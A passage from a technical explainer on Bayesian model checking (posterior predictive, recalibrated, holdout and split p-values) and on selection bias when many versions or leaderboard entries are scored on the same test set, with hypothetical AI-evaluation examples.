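so a 5% check can reject a right model up to 10% of the time. The proof is short. Let q be the probability that P is at most α. In those cases the underlying uniform quantity also averages at most α, because P is its average given the data. But the smallest average a uniform variable can have over any event of probability q is q/2, which it reaches when the event consists of its lowest values. So q/2 can't exceed α, and q can't exceed 2α.

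Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson built examples that reach this limit. In a rescaled version of one of them, numbers come equally often from two sources, A, which is uniform between 0 and 10, and B, which is uniform between 9 and 19. The analyst sees a number but not its source. Her test statistic is the number's distance from the outer end of its source's range, which is 0 for A and 19 for B. Suppose she sees 9.4. If it came from A, the distance is 9.4, and 6% of A's numbers are at least that far out. If it came from B, the distance is 9.6, and 4% of B's numbers are at least that far out. Both sources are equally likely given 9.4, so the p-value is the average, 5%. The p-value is also 5% for every other number between 9 and 10, and a tenth of all numbers fall there, so a check at the 5% level rejects the right model 10% of the time.

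The example idealises a problem in population genetics, where researchers screen out people of mixed ancestry. It requires that the analyst can't tell which parameter value applies and that different values make different observations extreme, which is an unusual combination. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson warn that something similar could happen in intrusion detection on computer networks, when an analyst doesn't know which application produced a record and different applications use different ports. They say posterior predictive p-values seem very conservative in everyday models.

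Doubling the p-value protects against the worst case, in which the check rejects good models too often. *Testing with p\*-values* (Wang, 2020) proves that no smaller multiplier works for all p-values of this kind. But doubling worsens the more common problem, which is that the check rejects too rarely. In the normal example with w = 0.5, it lowers the rejection rate of a 5% check from 0.2% to about 0.03%. No fixed multiplier can restore the lost power, because there is no limit on how conservative the p-value can be.

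### Combining many p-values

Analysts often compute many posterior predictive p-values, perhaps one for each task or group of patients, and want a single verdict. Fisher's method sums −2 log p over them and rejects the model if the total is too large. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson show that with enough independent p-values from the same distribution, the method rejects a correct model no more often than it should, even without doubling the p-values.

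Pooling checks of this kind makes them more conservative because bunched p-values produce smaller totals. For 100 independent checks of the normal mean with w = 0.5, uniform p-values would give an average total of 200, and the 5% threshold is 234. The posterior predictive p-values give an average of about 160, with much less variation, so the combined check practically never rejects a correct model.

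An analyst who looks only at the smallest p-value and applies the standard correction for the number of independent checks can, in the worst case, reject a correct model up to 9.75% of the time with many checks at a nominal 5% level. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson show that, in general, she can do no better than to double every p-value before applying the correction.

Checks on the same data set are rarely independent. Wang gives rules for combining p\*-values under any form of dependence. These p\*-values include posterior predictive p-values and are exactly the averages of ordinary valid p-values. The analyst can double their plain average or multiply their geometric mean by e, about 2.718. Either result is a valid p-value, meaning that a test based on it rejects a correct model no more often than the nominal rate.

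She should be more careful with Simes's method, which multiplies the k-th smallest of K p-values by K/k and takes the smallest result. It is valid for independent ordinary p-values but can fail for this wider class, where doubling the result makes it safe. Wang shows the failure with two independent p\*-values, each equal to 0.2 with probability 0.4 and to 0.7 otherwise. Simes's method turns them into a number that averages 0.476, but even a p\*-value must average at least 0.5.

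### Ten tasks with one pass rate

A hypothetical evaluation of an AI agent shows how much the p-value depends on the test statistic. A developer runs the agent 20 times on each of ten tasks. It succeeds in 2 of the 20 runs on each of five tasks, and in 18 of the 20 on each of the other five. She fits a model in which every run has the same chance of success, with a uniform prior on that chance. The agent succeeded in 100 of the 200 runs, so her posterior for the chance of success has a mean of 50% and a 95% credible interval of about 43% to 57%.

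She first checks the total number of successes. The replicated totals spread symmetrically around 100, and the observed total is 100, so the p-value is 0.52, slightly above one half because totals are whole numbers and ties count. Any ten tasks with 100 successes in all would give nearly the same p-value, whether they were identical or a mixture of easy and hard. She fitted the pass rate to the total, so she can't use the total to detect that the model is wrong.

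Next she checks the variance between tasks. Each task's count is 8 away from the average of 10, so the sample variance of the counts is 10 × 64/9, or about 71. If every run had the same pass rate of around 50%, the variance would be about 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5. The distribution of the sample variance depends slightly on the pass rate, but it hardly changes between 43% and 57%, so this p-value is close to uniform when the model is right. None of her simulations comes near 71, so the p-value is zero to as many decimal places as she would report.

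The failure matters because the agent doesn't have a 50% chance of success on any of the ten tasks, and its chance on a new task of the same kind is probably close to 10% or 90%. The interval of 43% to 57% is also far too narrow for such tasks in general, because it treats the evaluation as 200 independent runs. That gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, while treating the evaluation as a sample of ten tasks gives about 13.

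If the developer then fits a separate pass rate to each task, with a uniform prior on each, the variance between tasks is no longer a useful statistic, because the new model has been fitted to the individual counts. Its simulations have an average variance of about 63, and the p-value for the observed 71 rises to roughly 0.2. To test this model, she needs a feature of the data that ten separate pass rates can't reproduce, such as whether failures come in streaks within a task.

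## Is the non-uniformity a fault, and which repairs work?

Statisticians agree that posterior predictive p-values tend to bunch around one half, but they disagree about whether this is a fault. Critics want a p-value that rejects a correct model at a known rate and a wrong model as often as possible. Andrew Gelman, who has defended posterior predictive checks for decades, wants to see where a fitted model fails to reproduce the data and does not mind if some checks almost never reject a model.

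### The critics' case

Bayarri and Berger say the posterior predictive check is easy to compute and allows improper priors, but that its main weakness is that it uses the data twice. They want p-values to be uniform so that a value such as 0.04 means the same thing in every problem.

One of their examples shows how weak the check can be. Under the model, the observations are normal with mean 0 and unknown variance, and the statistic is the distance of the sample mean from 0. Suppose the four observations are 99.9, 100, 100 and 100.1. The model is obviously wrong, and a t-test gives a p-value below one in a billion. But with the usual flat prior on the logarithm of the variance, the posterior predictive p-value is 0.12.

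The model fixes the mean at 0, so it can fit four values near 100 only with a standard deviation of about 100. The average of four such observations has a standard deviation of about 50, so a sample mean of 100 is only two standard deviations from 0. No set of four observations, however extreme, can bring this p-value below 0.12. Simulating from the single best estimate of the variance, instead of averaging over the posterior, gives the plug-in p-value, which has a lower limit of 0.046.

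### Gelman's reply

Gelman accepts the mathematics but doesn't think a p-value has to be uniform. He calls any function of the data that is uniform when the model is right a "u-value", and treats the posterior predictive p-value as a probability statement about future data. A value of 0.4 means that, if the model is right, there is a 40% chance that the statistic in a new data set will exceed the one observed. He considers this as well calibrated as any other probability derived from a model. He also assumes that all his models are false, so he isn't trying to reject as many as possible. He doesn't want the test to reject a model whose predictions fit the data.

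Gelman's first example is the single observation of 500 with a prior standard deviation of 100, where the posterior predictive p-value is 0.486, which he thinks is the right answer. Raising the prior standard deviation from 50 to 5,000 hardly changes the posterior or the posterior predictive p-value, but it raises the u-value from about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ to 0.46. Gelman objects to a measure of fit that depends so heavily on a part of the model with almost no influence on the conclusions.

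In his second example, Gelman finds the posterior predictive check inappropriate. An analyst has a normal model for 1,000 cases but has observed only ten, and she wants to check skewness. Computing the skewness of those ten would work well. But if she fills in the 990 missing values by simulating them from the fitted model, then compares the skewness of the completed data with that of 1,000 fresh simulated values, the check will almost never reject, even if the ten real values are clearly skewed, because 99% of the "observed" data now come from the model. He recommends avoiding measures that contain more than a very small amount of imputed information.

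Gelman later argued about the first example with the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, in an email exchange published as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. Greenland would take an observation of 500 as a sign that someone had misrecorded the data or badly misunderstood the problem, and would want a check to warn him. Gelman replied that the posterior is still fine for future inferences.

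They also disagreed about whether the check uses the data twice. Gelman said that "using the data twice" has no mathematical definition, and that a probability conditional on the data uses them once. Greenland pointed out that the observed data y appear twice in the formula Pr( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y ), and compared the check to testing a classifier on the data used to build it. He added that some excellent methods use data twice, so doing so does not by itself settle whether the check is good.

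Evans's idea that the harm comes from checking something the fit has already matched is more useful here than counting how often the data appear in a formula. It applies to the single observation of 500 and to the four values near 100, which determine both the estimated variance and the statistic. It does not explain the missing-data example, because the normal model never adjusts to skewness. That check fails because the analyst is mostly comparing the model's simulations with each other.

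The choice between the two positions depends on what the analyst wants to conclude. The value 0.486 is a reasonable answer if she only wants to know whether the fitted model reproduces the sample mean, but it's worthless as evidence that the model is right, because a wrong model would have given nearly the same number. Greenland suggested always reporting a prior-based or recalibrated check next to the posterior predictive one, which would show readers when the two disagree.

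### Removing the statistic from the fit

Bayarri and Berger propose to remove the statistic's influence on the posterior before using the statistic in the check. If f(data | θ) is the probability density of the data and f(t_obs | θ) is the density of the observed statistic, their partial posterior is

partial posterior ∝ prior × f(data | θ) / f(t_obs | θ)

The analyst draws θ from this distribution, simulates new data and computes the p-value as usual. For the four values near 100, dividing by the density of the sample mean leaves only the spread around that mean to estimate the variance. The partial posterior predictive p-value then exactly equals the t-test p-value.

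Their second example uses an exponential model, a common choice for waiting times, and takes the shortest wait as the statistic. Suppose four buses each arrive after exactly ten minutes. The exponential model predicts very uneven waits, so these data are about the strongest possible evidence against it. Yet the posterior predictive p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, so a check at the 5% level does not reject the model. The partial p-value is zero. The problem shrinks in larger samples because the shortest wait has little influence on the estimated average. A 5% posterior predictive check rejects a correct exponential model 2.1% of the time with ten observations and 4.7% with 100.

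For linear regression with known noise variance and a flat prior, they obtain exact results for any statistic that is a weighted sum of the responses. Suppose the fitted values account for half of the statistic's variance. A one-sided 5% check then rejects a correct model 5% of the time with the partial p-value, 1% with the plug-in p-value, and 0.2% with the posterior predictive p-value. Robins and colleagues found the same ranking in large samples for a much wider class of models. Averaging over the posterior to account for uncertainty about θ makes the check more conservative here than ignoring that uncertainty.

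Bayarri and Berger also define a conditional predictive p-value. The analyst chooses a second statistic that contains as much information about θ as possible without involving the first, and computes the posterior from that second statistic alone. The conditional and partial versions agree in all of Bayarri and Berger's continuous examples, and Robins and colleagues proved that they also agree in large samples. Bayarri and Berger recommend the partial version for routine use because it is easier to compute.

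It still takes more work than the ordinary check. If the analyst has a formula for f(t_obs | θ), she can reuse her existing posterior draws by weighting each by 1/f(t_obs | θ). Without a formula, she has to estimate the density by simulation. In either case, she must repeat the calculation for every new statistic.

The method can also revert to a prior predictive check when the statistic contains all the information about θ, as Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) note in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*. For example, if the statistic is the mean of a normal sample, removing it from the fit leaves no information about θ, so the partial posterior is just the prior. If that prior is flat, the analyst can't compute a p-value.

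### Recalibrating the p-value

Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, keep the check and adjust its p-value. The analyst draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a data set, fits the model to it and computes its posterior predictive p-value. She repeats this, say, 1,000 times. The recalibrated p-value is the share of simulated p-values no larger than the one from the real data. It is uniform when the prior and the model are right, apart from simulation error and ties.

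This is called double simulation because each of the 1,000 data sets needs its own posterior and its own set of replicated data. It can take 1,000 times as long as the original analysis, and it requires a proper prior to draw from. Robins and colleagues proposed simulating the data sets from the fitted model instead. Their version works with an improper prior but needs just as many fits.

Moran and colleagues argue that recalibration does not by itself give a check more power. They point out that passing any variable through its own cumulative distribution function makes it uniform, but if the variable could not detect a wrong model before, it can't afterwards. This is correct, but easy to read too much into.

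For one observation from a normal model with variance 1 and a prior variance of 1, w = 0.5 in the earlier notation. If the true mean is 4, which is almost impossible under the prior, the ordinary 5% check rejects the model when the observation exceeds 4.03, which happens 49% of the time. Recalibration lowers the cut-off to 2.33, and the check then rejects 95% of the time. It also raises the rate of rejecting a correct model from 0.2% to 5%. The analyst could get exactly the same results by rejecting whenever the original p-value is below 0.17.

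Recalibration thus restores the power that an analyst loses by applying the wrong threshold. But it keeps the p-values in the same order, so it can't help if a wrong model's p-values are no more extreme than a right model's. It may also restore power to detect problems she doesn't care about. In this example, the recalibrated value equals Box's prior-based p-value, so it mainly detects a bad prior, which is what Gelman objects to.

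With a flat prior, the posterior predictive p-value for a normal mean is always 0.5, so it gives recalibration no information about whether the model fits. Moran and colleagues show this with data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of many observations varies as much as a single one. They fit a normal model with known variance and check the sample mean. In the limit where the prior no longer matters, both recalibrated p-values are uniform whether the data are normal or Cauchy. The p-values then vary only through simulation noise, so the recalibrated value is effectively random.

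Their regression experiment is less extreme. They simulated 50 observations with 100 input variables and fitted a Bayesian ridge regression, in which a prior pulls the coefficients towards zero. When they made the prior too weak, the model overfitted badly. They measured misfit by the average squared residual, scaled by the noise variance, and repeated the simulation 100 times. The ordinary p-values stayed close to 0.5 for every prior. Both recalibrated versions varied much more but still did not reject the overfitted models, although a check on held-out data did.

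Recalibration should do better in Gelman's missing-data example, where he expects it to work because the calibration step averages over the noise from the missing values. But the ten real values shift the p-value only slightly, so the analyst would need enough simulations to measure such small shifts.

### Checking against held-out data

The holdout predictive check of Moran and colleagues avoids double use by splitting the data. The analyst fits the model to one part, simulates data from the fitted model, and compares the simulated data with the other part.

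The normal mean with a flat prior shows how this helps. Suppose there are n observations with variance 1. The analyst fits the model to the first half, whose mean is ȳ₁, and checks the mean of the second half, ȳ₂. Each half has n/2 observations, so the posterior is

θ | first half ~ N( ȳ₁, 2/n )

The mean of n/2 simulated observations varies around θ with a further variance of 2/n, which gives

ȳ_rep | first half ~ N( ȳ₁, 4/n )

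If the model is right, ȳ₁ and ȳ₂ are independent, each with variance 2/n around the true mean. The difference ȳ₂ − ȳ₁ therefore has variance 4/n as well. The p-value is

p = 1 − Φ(z), where z = √n (ȳ₂ − ȳ₁) / 2

and z has a standard normal distribution, so p is exactly uniform for any even sample size. The second half's mean played no part in the fit, so the gap between it and the prediction is as variable as the model expects.

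Moran and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, holdout p-values become uniform in large samples for any statistic that is approximately normal. In the Cauchy example, the holdout check's power approaches 100% because the means of the two halves differ by a Cauchy-distributed amount that doesn't shrink as the sample grows, while the normal model predicts a smaller and smaller difference. If the model's variance is 1, a two-sided 5% check rejects about 88% of the time with 50 observations in each half. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary check would also detect Cauchy data with a better statistic, such as the largest value. They argue for holding out data because analysts often can't tell how closely a statistic is tied to the fit.

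Splitting the data has the same disadvantages here as in any train-test split. The analyst has less data for both the fit and the check, and her p-value depends on how she split it. She can't use a statistic that needs all the observations together. She also checks a model fitted to only half of the data, and that model may overfit more than the one she will use.

### Calibration without power

A uniform p-value does not guarantee a useful check. In an earlier example, 50 observations had a true variance of 2 while the model assumed 1, and the posterior predictive check on the sum of squared deviations nearly always rejected the model. The holdout check on the mean rejects it only 17% of the time, and more data does not raise that rate. Both ȳ₁ and ȳ₂ become more precise, but the spread the model predicts for their difference shrinks in proportion, and the analyst still has only one difference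 to judge by.

In *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, Li and Huggins (2022) independently proposed the same holdout check, which they call a single split check, and analysed this weakness. The check's power approaches 100% if the model can't match the average value of the statistic. Otherwise, it settles at a level that depends on how variable the data are compared with the model.

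They tested this with a Poisson model, a standard model for counts that forces the variance to equal the mean. The simulated counts had a variance either above or below their mean. The table shows how often each check on the mean rejects the wrong model at the 5% level. The single-split figures follow from their large-sample theorem, and the others come from their simulations with up to 50,000 counts.

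| True variance ÷ model's variance | Posterior predictive check | Single split | Divided split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | almost 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.6% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 4% | under 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| 21 | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| 201 | 0% | 89% | 100% |

The last column shows their remedy, the divided split check. The analyst divides the data into many groups, runs a single split check in each, and uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to see whether the resulting p-values are uniform. With 5,000 observations, they would use 64 groups of about 78. The p-values pile up near 0 and 1 when the data are too variable, and bunch in the middle when the data are not variable enough. The test can detect both patterns because it uses 64 p-values.

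The number of groups is a compromise. If there are too many, each group is too small for its p-value to be uniform, and the check rejects too many correct models. Li and Huggins recommend slightly fewer groups than the square root of the sample size. Even then, the divided check rejected too often in their Poisson simulations when they fitted each model to 10% or 90% of its group, so they advise splitting each group in half.

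Both split checks can also fail when the prior is strong and misleading. Li and Huggins placed the true Poisson rate at the prior's 95th percentile and varied how many observations the prior was worth. The single check rejected too many correct models once the prior contributed about 10% of the information in the posterior, and the divided check did so at 1%. They report no such failure for the ordinary posterior predictive check, probably because it is already so conservative.

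Results in small samples are mixed. Li and Huggins applied the checks to Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light. For the standard deviation, the two-sided posterior predictive p-value was 0.944, as expected for a quantity the normal model has fitted. The single split gave 0.000, which probably depends on which half received the two low outliers. For the 95th percentile, the posterior predictive check gave 0.010 and the single split gave 0.762. The divided check, with only about nine measurements per group, detected no misfit in any of five statistics.

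### What to hold out

When observations come in groups or in time order, the choice of split determines what the check can detect. Suppose the mean of 100 observations rises by 0.5 halfway through. If the analyst fits the first half and checks the second, the one-sided normal-mean check will detect the change 80% of the time. If she splits at random, both halves contain the same mixture of early and late observations, and the check will reject hardly more often than if the mean had stayed constant.

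Li and Huggins found a real case in data on 2013 flights from New York. They regressed the length of delays on month, day of the week and distance. The posterior predictive p-value was 0.132, and a single split that mixed dates gave 0.626. When they fitted the model to the earlier flights and checked it on the later ones, the p-value was 0.000. The model described the year's delays fairly well but did not predict later ones from earlier ones. A divided check with mixed dates also gave 0.000, so the model had subtler faults within the period too.

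For grouped data, the analyst can hold out some observations from every group or hold out entire groups. The hypothetical AI agent has a pass rate of 10% on five tasks and 90% on the other five. A model fitted to some of the runs on each task will probably predict the remaining runs on those tasks well, but the developer has to hold out whole tasks to find out whether it can predict new ones. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Gelman describes the same problem for group averages that fall into two clusters. If the analyst models them with a single normal distribution, plenty of data per group will give good predictions for the existing groups but not for new ones.

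Li and Huggins simulated such a model with eight observations per group and between 20 and 200 groups. When the group averages came from a skewed distribution instead of a normal one, checks that held out entire groups detected the skew far more often than the posterior predictive check. The posterior predictive check outperformed every split check when the fault was too much variation within groups and the statistic was the average of the groups' 75th percentiles. The fit evidently did not absorb that fault, so splitting the data only reduced power.

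HiBayES (2025), the UK AI Security Institute's framework for AI evaluation statistics, uses hierarchical models, which are made for grouped data of this kind. Anyone who checks such a model faces the same choice between holding out runs and holding out tasks. Holding out tasks is the relevant check if readers will treat the result as a prediction about tasks outside the evaluation.

### Leaving out one observation at a time

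An analyst with too little data to hold out half of it can leave out one observation at a time. She fits the model to the others and computes the probability, under that fit, of a value no larger than the one she left out. Repeating this for all n observations gives the leave-one-out probability integral transform (LOO-PIT) values. Each is approximately uniform if the model is right. She usually doesn't need to fit the model n times, because she can reweight the draws from a single fit to the full data.

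The values are not independent, however, since each observation helps to predict all the others. For the normal mean with a flat prior and variance 1, the gap between an observation and the mean of the rest is

y_i − ȳ_(−i) = [n/(n−1)] × (y_i − ȳ)

Each gap has the distribution the model predicts, so each LOO-PIT value is exactly uniform. But the gaps add up to zero, because deviations from the sample mean do. With two observations, one LOO-PIT value is 1 minus the other. With n observations, each pair of gaps has a correlation of −1/(n−1). A linear regression with p coefficients imposes p such constraints.

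The LOO-PIT values are therefore spread more evenly than independent uniform values, so a standard test of uniformity rejects too rarely. Tesso and Vehtari show that the dependence fades as the sample grows but remains important when the effective number of parameters is large relative to the number of observations. Leaving out observations corrects each p-value, but the overall test can still be conservative.

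They propose three tests that allow for dependence. One of them, for continuous data, sorts the LOO-PIT values and compares the smallest with the known distribution of the smallest of n uniform values, the second smallest with that of the second smallest, and so on. This gives n new p-values, p_1 to p_n, which the analyst combines as

T = (1/n) × [tan((0.5 − p_1)π) + … + tan((0.5 − p_n)π)]

She compares T with the upper tail of a standard Cauchy distribution. A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while a very small one adds a very large amount. If one of 100 p-values is 0.0001 and the rest are 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.01. Correlation between the p-values has little effect on the tail because such extreme terms dominate it.

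The combined p-value is not uniform. The approximation holds only in the tail, so a check at the 5% level rejects a correct model about 5% of the time, but a combined value of 0.4 can't be interpreted this way. Tesso and Vehtari report that their tests have much more power than tests that assume independence. Moran and colleagues avoid the dependence by splitting the data only once, which leaves fewer data for fitting the model.

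### Models that generate data

Dutta and Moran extend holdout checks to models built to generate realistic data, such as images. These models often assume that each observation depends on a few hidden variables, called latent variables. The developer fits the model with a simple prior for the latent variables, usually a normal distribution. Data simulated from that prior often look unrealistic, so developers increasingly work out which latent values the fitted model assigns to real observations and sample from those instead.

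The aggregated posterior predictive check tests this two-step procedure. The analyst splits the data into three parts, fits the model on the first, estimates the distribution of latent values from the second, and compares simulated data with the third.

Dutta and Moran tried this on probabilistic principal component analysis, a model that explains ten measurements by two latent variables. They used 5,000 observations for each of the first two parts and 1,000 for the third, and ran 500 trials. When the true latent variables were normal, as the model assumes, sampling latent values from either the prior or the estimated distribution gave approximately uniform p-values. When the true values fell into two clusters, simulations from the prior almost always failed the check, but those from the estimated distribution still gave approximately uniform p-values.

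In the second case, the check passed even though the model's prior was wrong. Dutta and Moran intended this, because the procedure still generated realistic data. They agree with Gelman that a false model can be good enough for its purpose, but they test the model on new data with a calibrated p-value.

Their check needs a holdout much smaller than the other two parts, because it treats the fitted parameters and the estimated latent distribution as exact. For the normal mean, suppose the analyst estimates θ from m observations, simulates from that single estimate, and checks the mean of k new ones. The simulated mean has variance 1/k, but the gap between the new mean and her estimate has variance 1/k + 1/m. With equal halves, a one-sided 5% check therefore rejects a correct model 12% of the time. Averaging over the posterior, which makes the ordinary check more conservative, would bring the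 holdout check's rate back to 5%. By the same arithmetic, Dutta and Moran's five-to-one ratio could raise the rejection rate to as much as 6.7%, a difference that 500 trials could easily miss.

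## What happens when the best of many settings is chosen on the test set?

A held-out test set gives a valid check only while nobody uses it to make choices. Developers often try several versions of a system on the same test set and report the one that scores best. That version's score is partly due to luck, so it tends to be too high.

Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse:

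selection bias = expected value of (winner's observed score − winner's true score)

The true score is the average the system would get over an endless supply of similar items. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) define the bias relative to this score for language-model leaderboards. They point out that each model's score is unbiased until someone ranks the models by score, and that no single model's standard error accounts for the ranking.

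### Twenty settings and 200 prompts

Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a chatbot's safety instructions and wants the one with the lowest attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that the model complies with. She runs all 20 on the same 200 prompts. Unknown to her, the versions are equally good, and each has a true rate of 10%. The standard error of each observed rate is

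√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 2.1 percentage points

so nearly all of the 20 results will fall between 5% and 15%. If their errors are independent, the lowest will average about 6%. The usual 95% confidence interval around 6% runs from 2.7% to 9.3%, which excludes the true rate. On 200 fresh prompts, the winning version would average 10%, like all the others.

Suppose her company releases any version with an observed rate of at most 6%. A single bad version picked in advance would pass by luck about 3% of the time. With the same threshold and prompts, the best of 20 such versions passes with probability 1 − 0.968²⁰, or 48%, because it fails only if all 20 fail.

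| Versions tried | Average lowest rate, independent errors | Average lowest rate, errors correlated at 0.8 | Chance that the best passes, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 8.9% | 15% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 8.5% | 28% |
| 20 | 6.2% | 8.2% | 48% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 7.9% | 80% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 7.6% | 96% |

The errors would not be independent, because all the versions are tested on the same prompts. If the sample happens to contain many easy-to-refuse prompts, every version looks safer than it is. Only the part of the error specific to each version affects which one wins, and with a correlation of 0.8 that part has a standard deviation of √0.2 × 2.1, or about 0.95 points. The lowest of 20 rates then averages 8.2%, and the best version passes about 14% of the time. This is much better than 48% but still more than four times the rate for a single version.

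If the developer fixed the 20 versions before testing, she can correct for choosing the best one by lowering the limit. With independent errors, a limit of 4% brings the chance of a wrong release back to about 3%. But the stricter limit also blocks more good versions. A version with a true rate of 5% would meet the 6% limit about 80% of the time, but the 4% limit only about a third of the time.

### When the bias is small

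The number of versions matters less than one might expect. For independent, roughly normal errors, the expected bias is at most

s × √(2 log k / n)

where k is the number of versions, n is the number of test items, log is the natural logarithm and s is the standard deviation of the score on a single item, here 0.3. Going from 20 versions to 400 doubles log k, so it raises this limit by only about 40%. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, notes that the bias may be absent or negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models.

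A larger test set helps more reliably. With 2,000 prompts instead of 200, the lowest of the 20 independent rates would average about 8.8%, and a version with a true rate of 10% would almost never score as low as 6%. Xu and colleagues use this relation to estimate that benchmark designers need about (δ/ε)² items to keep the winner's expected inflation below ε, where δ is the average inflation that luck would produce, scaled to a single item. In the safety example, keeping the inflation below one percentage point takes about 3,100 prompts if the errors are independent, and about 630 if they correlate at 0.8.

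The bias also shrinks when the versions' true rates differ widely. If one version had a true rate of 2% and the other 19 had 10%, it would nearly always be chosen, and its observed rate would average very close to 2%. The bias is largest when the true rates are nearly equal, which is common late in development, when the obvious improvements have been made and a developer is choosing between minor changes.

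### Two classic experiments

Statisticians working on gene data measured the effect of tuning long before language models. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated at least 1,000 artificial datasets for each experiment. Each dataset had 40 samples, split equally between two classes, and 6,000 random "genes" with no relation to the classes, so no classifier could have a true error below 50%.

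Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation. Shrunken centroids assign a sample to the class with the closer average profile, after pulling both averages towards the overall mean, and one setting controls the strength of the pull. Support vector machines draw a boundary between the classes, and had two settings to tune. For each dataset, they kept the settings with the lowest cross-validated error and compared that error with the result on 20,000 new samples. They reselected the genes for the support vector machine in every round of cross-validation, which avoided the mistake that Ambroise and McLachlan had described and left the choice of settings as the only leak.

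The winning cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for support vector machines, while the true error was 50% for both. The estimate was more than 20 points too low on 22% of the datasets for shrunken centroids and on 25% for support vector machines. A researcher with one such dataset could easily have reported a useful diagnostic test based on pure noise. To correct this, Varma and Simon used nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside each round of an outer cross-validation. The estimate for shrunken centroids then rose to 54.2%.

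When the setting with the lowest estimated error is chosen, that estimate is likely to be too low, and this holds for any noisy estimate. Suppose k settings have the same true error and each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it. If the estimates are independent, the lowest one falls below the true error with probability 1 − (1/2)^k, which is already 97% for five settings.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied more ordinary conditions. They used 13 benchmark datasets, most with several hundred or several thousand cases, and a classifier with two settings. In what they call the external protocol, a researcher tunes the settings once on all the data and then runs cross-validation with those settings fixed. In the internal protocol, she tunes them again in every round, using only that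 round's training data.

The external protocol gave a lower error on all 13 datasets. The difference was usually between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, but reached 1.2 points on a breast cancer dataset, where the error was 26.3% instead of 27.5%. These differences are much smaller than Varma and Simon's, as expected with more data, real signals and few settings. They still matter for comparing methods, because the gaps between good classifiers are often just as small.

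Cawley and Talbot demonstrated this with a shortcut that many published studies had used. The researcher tunes on the first five of 100 random splits, takes the median of each setting and uses those medians for all 100. Three classifiers had almost the same average rank across the 13 datasets when all of them used the internal protocol. When only one used the shortcut, the difference in tuning made it appear significantly better than the other two, with an average rank of 1.2 against 2.4 for each of them.

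Reused test data explain only part of that advantage. Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison on artificial data, with separate test samples throughout, and the shortcut still produced lower errors. Taking the median of five tuning runs gives steadier settings than a single run, so it produces better classifiers. The score is still misleading because it measures a procedure that a researcher with only one dataset would not follow.

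Tuning too hard can also damage the system itself. On 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases, Cawley and Talbot adjusted the settings step by step to lower the cross-validated error. That error kept falling, but the average error on new cases stopped improving after 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. In another experiment, on real data, they gave the classifier a separate setting for every input variable. On a heart disease dataset, this improved the criterion they were tuning on but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%. A developer who tunes on her safety test may therefore end up with a worse system as well as an inflated score, and she won't be able to tell from the score that the system got worse.

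### How much luck is in a leaderboard?

A public leaderboard makes the same kind of choice among models from many developers. Xu and colleagues estimated the resulting bias on 14 language-model benchmarks. Nobody knows the models' true scores, so they simulated the luck by redrawing the test items:

1. They draw a random sample of m tasks, with replacement, from the benchmark's N tasks.
2. They rank the models on that sample and record how far the winner's score there exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark.
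3. They average this excess over 5,000 samples and multiply it by √(m/N), because smaller samples are noisier.

The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark because the usual method, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, can fail when several models are nearly tied. Redrawing whole tasks also preserves the correlation between models, since each task drawn includes every model's result.

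On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflated this score by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across all 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. On 12 benchmarks, they could not distinguish the leader from at least one other model.

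They checked the method by choosing the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It treats the tasks as independent draws and the list of models as fixed. It estimates only the luck involved in ranking those models, so it can't detect whether a developer trained on the tasks or spent months tuning against them. Keeping the tasks secret does not remove this bias, which comes from sampling noise.

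Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that developers who tune prompts on benchmark items are often answering the wrong question. The winning score describes how one prompt did on the items that selected it. A buyer wants to know how well the whole procedure works: if the developer ran the same search again with the same budget and deployed the result, how would it do on new items? They write this target as

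θ(B) = expected score on a new item of the prompt that a search with budget B returns

where the average covers the development items, the randomness of the search and the new item. With no search, the two questions have the same answer. In tuning experiments with 11 open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that accounting for selection could change the verdict on whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

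### When each choice depends on earlier scores

So far the developer has written all her versions before seeing any score. In practice, she tests one version, looks at its score, changes something and tests again. According to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), the score on a public leaderboard can then keep rising while true performance stays the same.

Researchers call this way of working adaptive reuse, and in the worst case it is much more harmful than picking the best of a fixed list. Prasad and colleagues credit its analysis in 2015 to Dwork and colleagues and to Blum and Hardt. In one simple attack, the test has n yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are coin flips, so nobody can truly do better than 50%. A developer creates k classifiers that answer at random, submits each one for a score, discards those that score 50% or less, and combines the rest by majority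 vote.

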